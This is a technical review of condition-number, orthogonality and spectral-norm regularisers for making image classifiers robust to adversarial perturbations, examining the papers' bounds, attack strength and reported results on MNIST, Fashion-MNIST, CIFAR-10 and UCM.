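A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and its weights do not naturally form a matrix. Singh and colleagues make one by flattening each filter into a column and putting the columns side by side. The first layer of their convolutional network has 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, which gives a 25 by 32 matrix. The second has 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels across 32 channels, which gives an 800 by 64 matrix.

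The 25 by 32 matrix can never satisfy WᵀW = I, because a 25-dimensional space cannot contain 32 mutually perpendicular unit vectors. This is harmless for the squared form above, although Bansal and colleagues call it a flaw of the penalty. Massart proved in *Orthogonal regularizers in deep learning* that the shape only adds a constant to the squared penalty, here 32 − 25 = 7 before multiplying by λ, and that the penalty reaches this minimum exactly when all 25 singular values equal 1. The shape does matter with other norms. If the penalty is the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, Massart showed that any wide matrix with singular values between 0 and √2 minimises it, so κ could be arbitrarily large.

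The reshaping raises a different problem, since the small matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch and not to the whole image. For example, a filter with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 computes a scaled difference between neighbouring pixels. As a matrix, it is a single column with norm 1, so κ = 1. The full convolution, however, stretches different inputs very unevenly. It outputs zero everywhere for a row of equal pixels, but multiplies the norm of a long row of alternating 1s and −1s by about √2. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) makes a related objection, that penalties on weights are well defined only for two-dimensional matrices such as those of fully connected layers.

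Each layer has its own λ. Singh and colleagues monitored the condition numbers during training and gave a larger λ to layers with a higher κ, checking accuracy on unperturbed validation images because a large λ reduces it. They deliberately did not choose λ by accuracy under attack, which would have tuned the defence to the test. But they report no values of λ and do not compare weaker and stronger penalties, so it is unclear whether robustness improves steadily as the penalty grows. Bansal and colleagues, who were interested only in ordinary accuracy, found that the penalty helped early in training but sometimes hurt slightly near the end, so they reduced λ in stages and finally set it to zero.

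### Gaps in the argument

The derivation uses the inverse of W, so W must at least have full column rank, meaning that it sends no nonzero input to zero. This is impossible for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs. The smallest example is W = [1 0], which keeps the first of two inputs and discards the second. Its only nonzero singular value is 1, so κ calculated from that value is 1. Adding δ = (0.01, 0) to the input x = (0.01, 1) changes the input by about 1 per cent but doubles the output from 0.01 to 0.02. With κ = 1, the inequality would allow the output to change by only about 1 per cent. Counting the discarded direction as a singular value of zero makes κ infinite, so the inequality holds but places no limit on the change in the output.

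Five of the seven weight layers in the two networks tested have fewer outputs than inputs. The convolutional network, which the paper labels A, has two fully connected layers after its convolutions, one from 3,136 inputs to 1,024 outputs and the other from 1,024 to 10. The fully connected network, B, goes from 784 pixels to 256 units, then to another 256, then to 10 classes. The two exceptions are A's first convolution, taken patch by patch, and B's middle layer. Singh and colleagues nevertheless report finite condition numbers throughout, so they must have left the discarded directions out of the calculation.

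Another gap is that κ ignores scale. This is harmless for the final scores, but inside a network the constant vector can make scale matter. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 100 and subtracts 99 from each entry. The input (1, 1) gives the output (1, 1). Lowering the first coordinate of the input by 0.01 changes the output to (0, 1). The input has changed by 0.7 per cent and the output by 71 per cent, even though κ = 1. The inequality still holds for Wx, which is (100, 100) for the original input, but the next layer receives Wx only after the subtraction.

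Extending the argument from one layer to a network requires a further assumption about the activation functions. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) defines the condition number of a whole network as the largest possible ratio of relative output change to relative input change, for very small changes. For a network without constant vectors, this number is at most the product of the layers' condition numbers, multiplied by a factor for each activation function. The paper's list of functions with a finite factor includes the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The plain ReLU, which Singh and colleagues used, is not on the list because it can discard most of the signal, just as [1 0] does. It turns (0.01, −1) into (0.01, 0), so a 1 per cent change to the input can again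 double the output.

Even ignoring the ReLU, the product of the layers' condition numbers is too large to be useful. For network A, trained on MNIST digits, the penalty lowered the highest κ of any layer from 17.56 to 3.73. If all four layers had that maximum κ, the product would fall from about 95,000 to about 194. But changing every pixel by 0.1 moves an image by an l2 distance of 2.8, and no image of this size has a length above 28, so the relative change is at least 10 per cent. A product of 194 would then allow the scores to change by more than 19 times their own length, and a change equal to their length could already wipe out every score. At best, this product could rule out errors only for changes below about 0.5 per cent of the image's length, or roughly 0.005 per pixel. The smallest perturbation per pixel in the FGSM tests on this network was ten times that.

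None of this means that the penalty cannot help. A loose bound leaves the question to experiment.

### Results on digits and clothing

Singh and colleagues trained both networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothing in the same format. Each dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The penalty lowered the highest condition number in all four cases, by a factor of about 3 to 10, and reduced ordinary accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

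The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. The iterative attack is the basic iterative method, a form of PGD that starts from the original image. In the black-box test, the attacker could only query network A. The attacker began with 150 images, trained a small substitute network on A's outputs, and applied FGSM to the substitute.

| Data | Network | Attack | ε | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
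| MNIST | A | FGSM | 0.15 | 48.0 | 67.5 |
| MNIST | A | FGSM | 0.30 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | A | Iterative | 0.10 | 20.5 | 46.4 |
| MNIST | A | Iterative | 0.15 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| MNIST | A | Black-box | 0.30 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| MNIST | B | FGSM | 0.05 | 58.2 | 72.6 |
| MNIST | B | FGSM | 0.10 | 7.3 | 16.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | A | FGSM | 0.10 | 21.3 | 27.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | A | Iterative | 0.05 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
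| Fashion-MNIST | A | Iterative | 0.10 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | A | Black-box | 0.30 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | B | FGSM | 0.05 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | B | FGSM | 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The biggest gains in accuracy are where accuracy falls steeply as the attack budget grows, so a small improvement in tolerance there looks like a large one in accuracy. Comparing the budgets that reduce each network to the same accuracy is more informative. On MNIST, network A without the penalty scored 48.0 per cent under FGSM at ε = 0.15. By interpolation between the published figures, the penalised network falls to that accuracy at about ε = 0.18, so the attacker needs a budget about a fifth larger. The same calculation gives an increase of about a fifth for the other FGSM tests and about 30 per cent for the iterative attack on MNIST.

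These increases bear little relation to the drop in κ. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty cut network B's highest κ by a factor of more than 10, from 513 to 49, and the budget needed to reach the same accuracy grew by 18 per cent. On MNIST, it cut network A's highest κ by a factor of less than 5, and the budget grew by 22 per cent.

Singh and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, in which a large change to the image leaves the network's answer the same. They moved one image of a zero a distance of 20 along the direction that a layer of a fully connected network stretched least. The ordinary network still classified the altered image as a zero with a confidence of 0.999, while the penalised network's confidence fell to 0.105. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, the confidences were 0.916 and 0.454. This is consistent with the penalty raising small singular values, but the result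 comes from a single image, and sensitivity to large changes is a different property from robustness to small ones. In a network shaped like B, at least 528 of the 784 input directions would have no effect on the first layer's output, regardless of the penalty.

### How far to trust the attacks

Most of the white-box figures come from FGSM. On MNIST at ε = 0.15, the penalised network A had an accuracy of 67.5 per cent under FGSM but 3.2 per cent under the iterative attack. Its advantage over the ordinary network fell from 19.5 percentage points under FGSM to 2.5 under the iterative attack.

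The iterative attack was short. With a step size of 0.025, it took 2, 3, 6 and 9 steps for budgets of 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 respectively. A pixel needs six steps in one direction to reach the largest budget, which leaves only three to correct any steps in the wrong direction. Singh and colleagues describe no random restarts or tests with more steps. The remaining gain of 26 points at ε = 0.1 is the paper's strongest result and the one it is most important to test with a longer attack.

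They also tested a version of FGSM that adds random noise to the image, then takes a gradient step with the rest of the budget ε. The paper gives the size of the noise as 0.5, which is larger than any budget tested and would make the gradient step negative, moving the image the wrong way. This is probably a misprint for 0.05. Noise of that size would leave no gradient step at ε = 0.05, which fits the reported accuracy of 99.1 per cent, almost the same as with no attack. At larger budgets the results are close to those of plain FGSM with ε reduced by 0.05, so this attack adds little to the evidence.

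It is unclear whether these were white-box attacks in the usual sense. Singh and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone who knows the architecture and training data, and can use them to train the model before generating adversarial images. Under this definition, the attacker could have used the defended network's own weights or trained a separate copy. Using a copy makes the attack weaker, because the images have to transfer to the defended network.

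On the other hand, the penalty used alone shows none of the usual signs of gradient masking. The iterative attack lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, white-box attacks lower it more than the black-box attack does, and accuracy falls close to zero as the perturbation budget grows. At ε = 0.3, the penalty raises accuracy under the black-box attack by 5 points on MNIST and 8 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains cannot come from masking, because that attack does not use the defended network's gradients. The penalty therefore probably improved the decision boundaries slightly, at least against weak attacks.

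The results are much less credible when the penalty is combined with adversarial training. Singh and colleagues trained network A on MNIST images perturbed with ε = 0.3, with and without the penalty, and tested both versions with FGSM. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 95.3 per cent at ε = 0.1 to 87.3 per cent at 0.3. With it, accuracy rose from 96.6 to 97.9 per cent over the same range. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, so 97.9 per cent must be too high, by an unknown amount. Accuracy peaked at exactly the budget used in training, so the network may have learned to handle little beyond that particular perturbation. An iterative attack could have settled this, but the paper reports none for the adversarially trained networks. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy did not rise with the budget, and the combination gained about 3 points over adversarial training alone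 at most budgets.

The adversarially trained networks also provide the clearest evidence against κ as an explanation. Adversarial training raised the highest condition number in every case.

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | Penalty | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 17.56 | 3.73 | 121.78 | 23.49 |
| MNIST | B | 995.70 | 251.19 | 1192.47 | 14.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | A | 15.94 | 5.63 | 114.30 | 23.14 |
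| Fashion-MNIST | B | 513.33 | 49.01 | 875.87 | 26.48 |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network A had a κ of 121.78, more than 30 times that of the penalised network. Under FGSM at ε = 0.15, it scored 93.5 per cent, against 67.5 per cent for the penalised network. It may have done better partly because it was trained on the same kind of perturbation used in the test. Still, its κ was seven times that of the ordinarily trained network and its accuracy under FGSM was nearly twice as high, which is evidence against a high κ being a major cause of vulnerability.

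### Tests by other researchers

No independent team seems to have re-tested these networks with stronger attacks. The closest test applied the same kind of penalty to a larger network and harder images. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the squared penalty on WᵀW − I. They followed *Defensive Quantization* (2019), which had used an orthogonality penalty to stop low-precision networks from amplifying small disturbances. The attacks had an l∞ limit of 4/255, and PGD used nine gradient computations.

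| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.65 | 21.90 | 0.02 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 93.47 | 27.19 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 67.62 | 65.58 |

The penalty raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points under FGSM and by a negligible amount under PGD. The FGSM test also overstated accuracy. When Lee and Chandrakasan corrected it for vanishing losses and for the sharp corners of the ReLU, accuracy fell to 13.25 per cent with the penalty and 5.94 per cent without it. The correction barely changed the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

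Lee and Chandrakasan also found that some training methods only slow an attack down. They trained one network with increasingly strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and attacked it with PGD under an l2 budget of 0.5. After five steps its accuracy was 7.11 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for a network trained without any penalty. After 100 steps it was below 0.1 per cent. An orthogonality penalty may not have the same effect, but if it does, an attack of six or nine steps could overstate the network's robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan caution that their results vary with the architecture and the dataset. On a smaller network, their corrections to PGD did not lower the accuracy of the penalised version, so the CIFAR-10 result does not prove that the gains on MNIST were illusory.

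Savostianova and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly, although they used only FGSM. Two of their comparison methods force the columns of every weight matrix to stay perpendicular and of length 1 throughout training, so that κ is 1 in every layer. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.006, an ordinary network scored 46.4 per cent, and the two constrained networks scored 45.1 and 41.2 per cent. On MNIST with ε = 0.06, the ordinary network scored 93.3 per cent, one constrained network scored slightly higher, at 95.0 per cent, and the other scored only 62.6 per cent. The two constrained networks had the same architecture and the same κ, so something else must have caused the 32-point gap between them.

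## Later condition-number regularisers and low-rank networks

The penalty of Singh and colleagues also changes a layer's overall gain. Later regularisers target the condition number κ more directly, but the published experiments on two of them don't include adversarial attacks. Most of the attack results come from research on compressed networks, where κ can rise sharply.

### Why κ is hard to minimise

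Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, but the condition number κ can jump. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, define κ as the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, a common convention for matrices without an inverse. Under this definition, diag(1, t) has κ = 100 at t = 0.01 and κ = 1,000,000 at t = 0.000001. At t = 0 the second singular value no longer counts, so κ drops to 1, the value for perfect conditioning, even though a layer with this matrix discards every direction but one.

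For a matrix S whose smaller dimension is ν, they propose to minimise this instead:

r(S) = ½ ‖S‖₂² − (1/2ν) ‖S‖²_F

This is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average one. For a nonzero matrix, it is zero only when all ν singular values are equal, so diag(10, 0.1) has a penalty of about 25 and ten times the identity has none. If the largest singular value σ₁ is unique, with input direction v₁ and output direction u₁, the gradient is

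∇r(S) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − S/ν

Computing it takes only the largest singular value and its left and right singular vectors. A descent step of size η multiplies σ₁ by 1 − η(1 − 1/ν) and every other singular value by 1 + η/ν. With η = 0.1 and ν = 2, diag(10, 0.1) becomes diag(9.5, 0.105), and κ falls from 100 to about 90. Because the step multiplies each singular value by a factor, a singular value of exactly zero stays at zero. Training can also reduce the penalty without improving κ, since halving all the weights cuts r to a quarter but leaves κ unchanged.

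Nenov and colleagues tested the regulariser on the first layer of a two-layer network, using MNIST digits with added Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A lower signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means more noise.

| Penalty weight λ | κ of first layer | No noise | SNR 1 | SNR 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.1 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |
| 0.001 | 9.4 | 98.4 | 91.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.6 |
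| 0.1 | 1.45 | 96.8 | 93.7 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 84.3 |

Nenov and colleagues conclude that better-conditioned networks do better as the noise grows, but their figures support this only for the strongest penalties. A weak penalty cut κ from 43 to 9 but lowered accuracy under heavy noise by 9 points. The last two rows have almost the same κ, yet their accuracy differs by 10 points, so something besides κ must affect accuracy, possibly the size of the weights. The paper reports no tests with adversarial attacks.

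Baek (2025), in *Chebyshev Moment Regularization (CMR)*, penalises a smoothed logarithm of κ:

log σ_max − ½ log(σ_min² + c)

The small constant c keeps the expression finite when the smallest singular value is zero. Additional terms, computed from polynomials of WᵀW, influence how the singular values are spread between the smallest and the largest. The method needs the smallest and largest singular values of every layer at each step. It also caps the penalty's gradient at a set fraction of the training loss's gradient, which was one half in the experiment.

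The experiment tests whether a network can be trained at all from a deliberately bad starting point, which is what Baek means by calling the set-up "adversarial". It did not involve attacks on the images. The network had 15 layers and started from orthogonal matrices multiplied by 0.06. With ordinary training on MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and the layers had a mean κ of about 3,900. With the regulariser, accuracy reached about 86 per cent and κ was about 3.4 after five epochs.

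A scaled orthogonal matrix has κ = 1, so the starting point was not ill-conditioned, although Baek describes it that way. The high κ must have developed during training. The initial problem was the gain, because fifteen layers that each multiply a signal by 0.06 shrink it by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸. The result is useful for people training very deep networks, but it is not evidence about adversarial robustness.

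### How compression raises κ

Low-rank training saves memory by storing a layer's n × m weight matrix as a product of three smaller ones, W = USVᵀ. U and V have r perpendicular columns of length 1, and S is an r × r matrix. This takes r(n + m + r) numbers. A 512 × 512 layer has 262,144 weights in full but needs only 69,632 numbers at rank 64, a saving of 73 per cent. The nonzero singular values of W are those of S, so controlling the condition number κ requires work only on S.

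Savostianova and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with three low-rank methods that removed 80 per cent of the parameters. The condition number κ grew moderately in the full network and very sharply in the compressed ones. They suggest that the remaining singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* gives figures for one layer of VGG16, a larger image classifier. In the full network, the layer's singular values ranged from 0.94 to 1.86, so κ was 1.97. In a low-rank version, they ranged from 0.82 to 2.78, and κ was 3.38. Most of the increase in κ came from the largest singular value, which grew by about half. The low-rank layer therefore amplifies inputs more unevenly across directions and has a higher maximum gain, and either change could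 make the network easier to attack.

Pruning saves memory by setting individual weights to zero. If it removes every weight in a row, the corresponding output no longer responds to the input and the matrix loses rank. Its condition number κ is then infinite if zero singular values are included. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, argue that this is why networks lose robustness under heavy pruning, although moderate pruning can increase it.

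### Keeping the singular values in a narrow band

CondLR, the method of Savostianova and colleagues, keeps κ in every layer at or below a chosen limit, 1 + τ. After each update, it makes the columns of U and V perpendicular again, computes the singular values of S and takes their root mean square, s. It then moves any singular value outside the band s ± τs/(2 + τ) to the nearest edge. With s = 2 and τ = 0.5, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.4, so κ is at most 1.5. The number of operations grows with r³, which is small if the rank r is low. Because s is recomputed after each update, CondLR limits the ratio of the singular values but not their size.

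Its only attack test is FGSM. Under attack with ε = 0.006, about a fifth of the usual 8/255, the uncompressed VGG16 had 46.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The uncompressed LeNet-5 had 93.3 per cent accuracy on MNIST under attack with ε = 0.06.

| Low-rank training | CIFAR-10, 50% removed | CIFAR-10, 80% removed | MNIST, 50% removed | MNIST, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on κ (best of three methods) | 38.6 | 32.3 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
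| κ at most 1.5 | 48.8 | 37.9 | 96.1 | 92.9 |
| κ at most 1.1 | 52.1 | 37.6 | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| κ exactly 1 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 95.8 | 95.1 |

Low-rank training always worked better with a limit on the condition number κ than without one, but a lower limit was not always better. With half the CIFAR-10 network removed, tightening the limit from 1.1 to exactly 1 reduced accuracy by more than 10 points. With 80 per cent removed, κ = 1 worked best, but every version was less accurate under attack than the uncompressed network.

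The gain over the uncompressed network is also uncertain. At its best, CondLR was about 6 points ahead on CIFAR-10. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression* later tested an ordinary VGG16 with CondLR's attack code and the same ε, and the network scored 53.7 per cent. This score differs from that of CondLR's uncompressed baseline by 7 points, which is more than CondLR's best improvement.

### Penalising the spread of the singular values

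RobustDLRT, the method that *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression* introduces, uses a penalty instead of a hard limit:

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, with α² = ‖S‖²_F / r

Here α² is the average squared singular value, and R²/r is the variance of the squared singular values. If σ_r is the smallest singular value, the penalty bounds κ by

κ(S) ≤ exp( R(S) / (√2 σ_r²) )

For singular values of 1.1 and 0.9, κ is 1.22 and the bound is 1.28. For 10 and 0.1, κ is 100 but the bound is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰. The bound is informative only if σ_r is not too small, and the training procedure helps by regularly discarding the smallest singular values. Each iteration doubles the rank by adding directions from the gradient, trains S with the penalty, and then cuts the rank back. The user sets a threshold for discarding values instead of choosing a rank for each layer. Computing the penalty's gradient requires only products of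 small matrices.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes. The table shows accuracy under attack for VGG16 with about 94 to 96 per cent of its parameters removed.

| Data | Attack | ε | Uncompressed | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | Scaled gradient | 0.3 | 55.0 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| UCM | Jitter | 0.045 | 85.1 | 67.4 | 79.8 |
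| UCM | Mixup | 0.75 | 23.1 | 20.1 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled gradient | 0.3 | 35.0 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Jitter | 0.045 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 0.75 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 81.3 |

The scaled-gradient attack takes one step and changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The paper calls it ℓ2-FGSM, but ε limits the largest change to any pixel, as it does in ordinary FGSM. Only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε, so the attack changes the image less than FGSM does at the same ε. Jitter takes five steps and adds random noise to the network's class probabilities before computing the loss. Mixup also takes five steps and includes dimmed copies of the image in its loss.

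The Mixup result on CIFAR-10 overstates the network's robustness. With the penalty, the network scored 81.3 per cent under five steps of Mixup at ε = 0.75, but 32.8 per cent under one step of the scaled-gradient attack at ε = 0.3. Both tests used the same penalty strength, and robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so at ε = 0.75 it is at most about 33 per cent, and Mixup missed errors that the simpler attack found. The paper suggests that the penalty may protect against Mixup's dimmed copies because κ bounds relative changes, but does not test this.

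The benefit was smaller under the other attacks. The penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost to compression under the scaled-gradient attack, and half or more of it under Jitter. Results were similar under ordinary FGSM on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.006, where accuracy was 47.6 per cent for the low-rank network, 54.2 per cent with the penalty and 53.7 per cent for the uncompressed network. These figures may be somewhat too favourable, because on UCM the paper reports the best penalty strength separately for each attack. For VGG16 the strengths were 0.075, 0.2 and 0.15, but a deployed network must use a single strength. There are no results for PGD or AutoAttack.

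Another test used images that the attacker had prepared against the uncompressed network. On UCM with ε = 1, the penalised network classified 84.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 33.2 per cent for the uncompressed network. But the low-rank network without the penalty scored 76.0 per cent, so most of the apparent protection came from the attack transferring poorly to a different network. Poor transfer would not stop an attacker who had the compressed weights.

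The penalty also helped an uncompressed VGG16, but not at every strength. At its best strength, it raised accuracy on UCM from 55.0 to 68.0 per cent under the scaled-gradient attack with ε = 0.3. At a tenth of that strength, it lowered accuracy to 48.9 per cent. A weak penalty also did worse than none in the noise experiment of Nenov and colleagues.

### Pruned networks under AutoAttack

Feng and colleagues ran the strongest tests reported here. They combined pruning with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and removed 90 or 95 per cent of the weights. Their attacks included AutoAttack, with an l∞ budget of 8/255.

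On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network scored 54.1 per cent under AutoAttack after the new method removed 90 per cent of its weights. Two earlier pruning methods, HYDRA and MAD, scored 49.2 and 49.5 per cent. With 95 per cent of the weights removed, the new method scored 53.5 per cent and both earlier ones about 47.5. On CIFAR-100, with 90 per cent removed, the new method scored 27.3 per cent and the others about 24.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, a pruned VGG16 scored 15.6 per cent.

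They also trained the CIFAR-10 network with and without the term they call a condition number constraint. Under AutoAttack, the term raised accuracy from 49.9 to 54.1 per cent with 90 per cent of the weights removed, and from 45.6 to 53.5 per cent with 95 per cent removed. AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than PGD or the other attacks in the comparison, as expected, so these results show no sign of gradient masking. Elsewhere, the paper reports 72.76 per cent accuracy under PGD for a network of this design at 90 per cent sparsity, which is hard to reconcile with the 57.63 per cent in the main results.

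The improvement is good evidence for the term, but the term does not measure κ. It is a sum over the layers:

Σ_l log(0.0001 + ‖W_l‖²_F)

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so the penalty measures their overall size but not their spread. It is the same for diag(10, 0.1), where κ = 100, as for about 7.07 times the identity, where κ = 1. Its gradient is a multiple of W, so a gradient step on this term alone shrinks all the weights in a layer by the same proportion and leaves κ unchanged. Feng and colleagues did measure lower condition numbers in their networks. If the penalty caused this, it must have done so indirectly, through its effect on the rest of the training.

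Their theory has a similar problem. They derive the inequality

½ · L / ‖W‖ ≤ κ(W)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores, and conclude that κ must rise sharply as pruning makes ‖W‖ small. The derivation treats the network as one matrix. For a single matrix, L is at most 2‖W‖ in the l2 norm, because each of the two scores changes by at most ‖W‖ times the change in the input. The left-hand side is therefore never more than 1, while κ is never less than 1. The inequality is true for every matrix and does not force κ to rise. Halving W halves L too and leaves both sides as they were.

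### The missing factor for the activation function

All these methods control individual layers, and the theoretical case for them depends on a bound that combines the layers of the network. The bound includes a factor for each activation function, and in Savostianova and colleagues' version this factor is not finite for ReLU. VGG16, the main network in their experiments, normally uses ReLU, so the bound does not cover it.

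Their factor for the leaky ReLU is also too small. They calculate it for one number at a time and get 1. If the function multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, it turns the input (0, −1) into (0, −0.01). Raising the first entry of the input by 0.01 changes the input by 1 per cent of its length and the output by 100 per cent, so the factor is at least 100. VGG16 has 15 activation layers, and a factor of 100 for each would multiply the bound by 10³⁰.

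*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression* uses the same bound and assumes only that the activations are Lipschitz continuous. ReLU meets this condition, but the condition limits only the absolute change in the output, not the relative change. Feng and colleagues leave the activations out of their inequality, although they say they study ReLU networks.

Baek uses the ratio of each activation's steepest slope to a lower bound μ on its slope. The paper compares μ with the largest slope at a given input, but the proof requires μ to be no greater than the smallest slope. For ReLU, the smallest slope is zero, so the ratio is infinite. For tanh, the function in Baek's experiment, the slope approaches zero for large inputs, so the ratio is finite only if the inputs are bounded. None of these papers proves that lowering κ makes a practical ReLU network more robust, and the support for doing so is experimental.

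### Evidence that lower rank helps

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They measured how adversarial training changes the effective rank of the weights, which is the sum of the singular values divided by the Frobenius norm. The effective rank is 1.41 for a 2 × 2 identity matrix and 1.01 for diag(10, 0.1), which acts almost entirely along one direction.

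A small fully connected network was trained on MNIST and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, and both were then trained further on images perturbed with ε = 0.05. Adversarial training lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices and made them sparser. The effect was clearest in the first layer of the MNIST network and weaker in the convolutional network.

Langenberg and colleagues next tried to produce low rank and sparsity without adversarial training, by penalising the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) and the sum of the absolute weights. These penalties substantially reduced the share of correctly classified images that FGSM, 20 steps of PGD and another gradient-based attack could make the network misclassify. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness improved as the nuclear-norm penalty grew, but the strongest penalty reduced ordinary accuracy from 90.4 to 84.0 per cent. Adversarial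 training remained more effective and kept ordinary accuracy at 86.4 per cent. They conclude that low rank and sparsity do not fully explain the success of adversarial training.

Their theoretical argument can be illustrated with two-pixel images whose second pixel is always zero. A linear classifier with weights (1, 5) gives these images the same scores as one with weights (1, 0). An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can move the first classifier's score by 6ε and the second's by only ε. Removing a direction that carries no signal leaves accuracy unchanged and reduces how far an attacker can move the score.

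Part of the conflict with the κ papers comes from the definition of κ. The matrix that removes the second pixel is diag(1, 0). Its κ is 1 if the zero singular value is excluded and infinite if it is included. CondLR and RobustDLRT exclude zero singular values, so their networks can have both low rank and low κ. Such networks discard many directions and scale the rest by almost the same amount, which is compatible with the findings of Langenberg and colleagues.

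The definition removes only part of the conflict, because effective rank also falls when the remaining singular values become less equal. The nuclear-norm penalty tends to lower all of them by the same amount. If they start at 3, 2 and 1, κ is 3. Lowering each by 0.9 gives 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, and κ rises to 21. Lowering each by 1 gives 2, 1 and 0, and κ over the nonzero values falls to 2. The effective rank declines throughout, from 1.60 to 1.39 to 1.34. Singh and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised κ in all four of their comparisons. That rise and the fall in effective rank could both reflect the same change, in which the network suppresses directions that do little to distinguish the classes.

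Differences in the largest singular value could also explain why the results seem to conflict. Low-rank training without a penalty increased it in the VGG16 layer, and robustness fell. The nuclear-norm penalty and the term of Feng and colleagues both reduce it, and robustness rose. But a large gain does harm only in directions that add little to the margin, and one cannot identify those directions from κ or rank without the data. Varying κ while holding each layer's largest singular value fixed could separate the explanations, but none of these papers includes such an experiment.

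## Bounding the gain of every layer

Lowering a layer's spectral norm, its largest singular value, doesn't necessarily lower its condition number κ, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. Dividing all the weights by 10, for example, leaves κ unchanged. *Beyond NaN* (2022) describes a case where this matters, an attack on networks with a layer that solves an optimisation problem. The attacker picks inputs that make the smallest singular value of that layer's matrix zero. Limiting the largest singular value didn't stop the attack on any of the models tested.

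For classifiers, the spectral norm has one clear advantage over κ. Multiplying the bounds on the layers' spectral norms gives a bound on the gain of the whole network, which can be used to certify individual predictions.

### Estimating and penalising the largest singular value

Computing every singular value at each training step would be slow, so most methods use power iteration, which finds only the largest. It starts from a random vector v, computes u = Wv, replaces v with Wᵀu and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates and ‖Wv‖₂/‖v‖₂ approaches that value, the spectral norm.

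For diag(10, 0.1) and a starting vector v of (1, 1), the first ratio is 7.07. One round turns v into (100, 0.01), and the next ratio is within a millionth of 10. If the singular values were 10 and 9, the weaker direction would lose only 19 per cent of its relative size per round, so the estimate would converge more slowly. The estimate always approaches the spectral norm from below, because W stretches no vector by more than that.

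Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added this penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ_l σ₁(W_l)²

The gradient of the spectral norm penalty (λ/2)σ₁² for one layer is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix and u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding singular vectors. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) kept their estimate of v₁ from one training step to the next, and found that a single round of power iteration per step was then accurate enough. For the weight matrix diag(10, 0.1), a gradient step on this penalty reduces the 10 and leaves the 0.1 unchanged, whereas weight decay shrinks both by the same proportion.

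They aimed to improve accuracy on new images and ran no adversarial attacks. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty raised the test accuracy of a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100 from 63.9 to 69.7 per cent, compared with 67.1 for weight decay. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better. They also tracked the slope of the loss with respect to the input. During training it fell on the training images but rose on the test images, which is why they penalised the weights rather than the slopes at the training images.

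In the DenseNet layer they examined, the penalty left the singular values nearly equal, so in practice it can lower κ too. Adversarial training left these values very uneven, which fits the high κ that Singh and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks.

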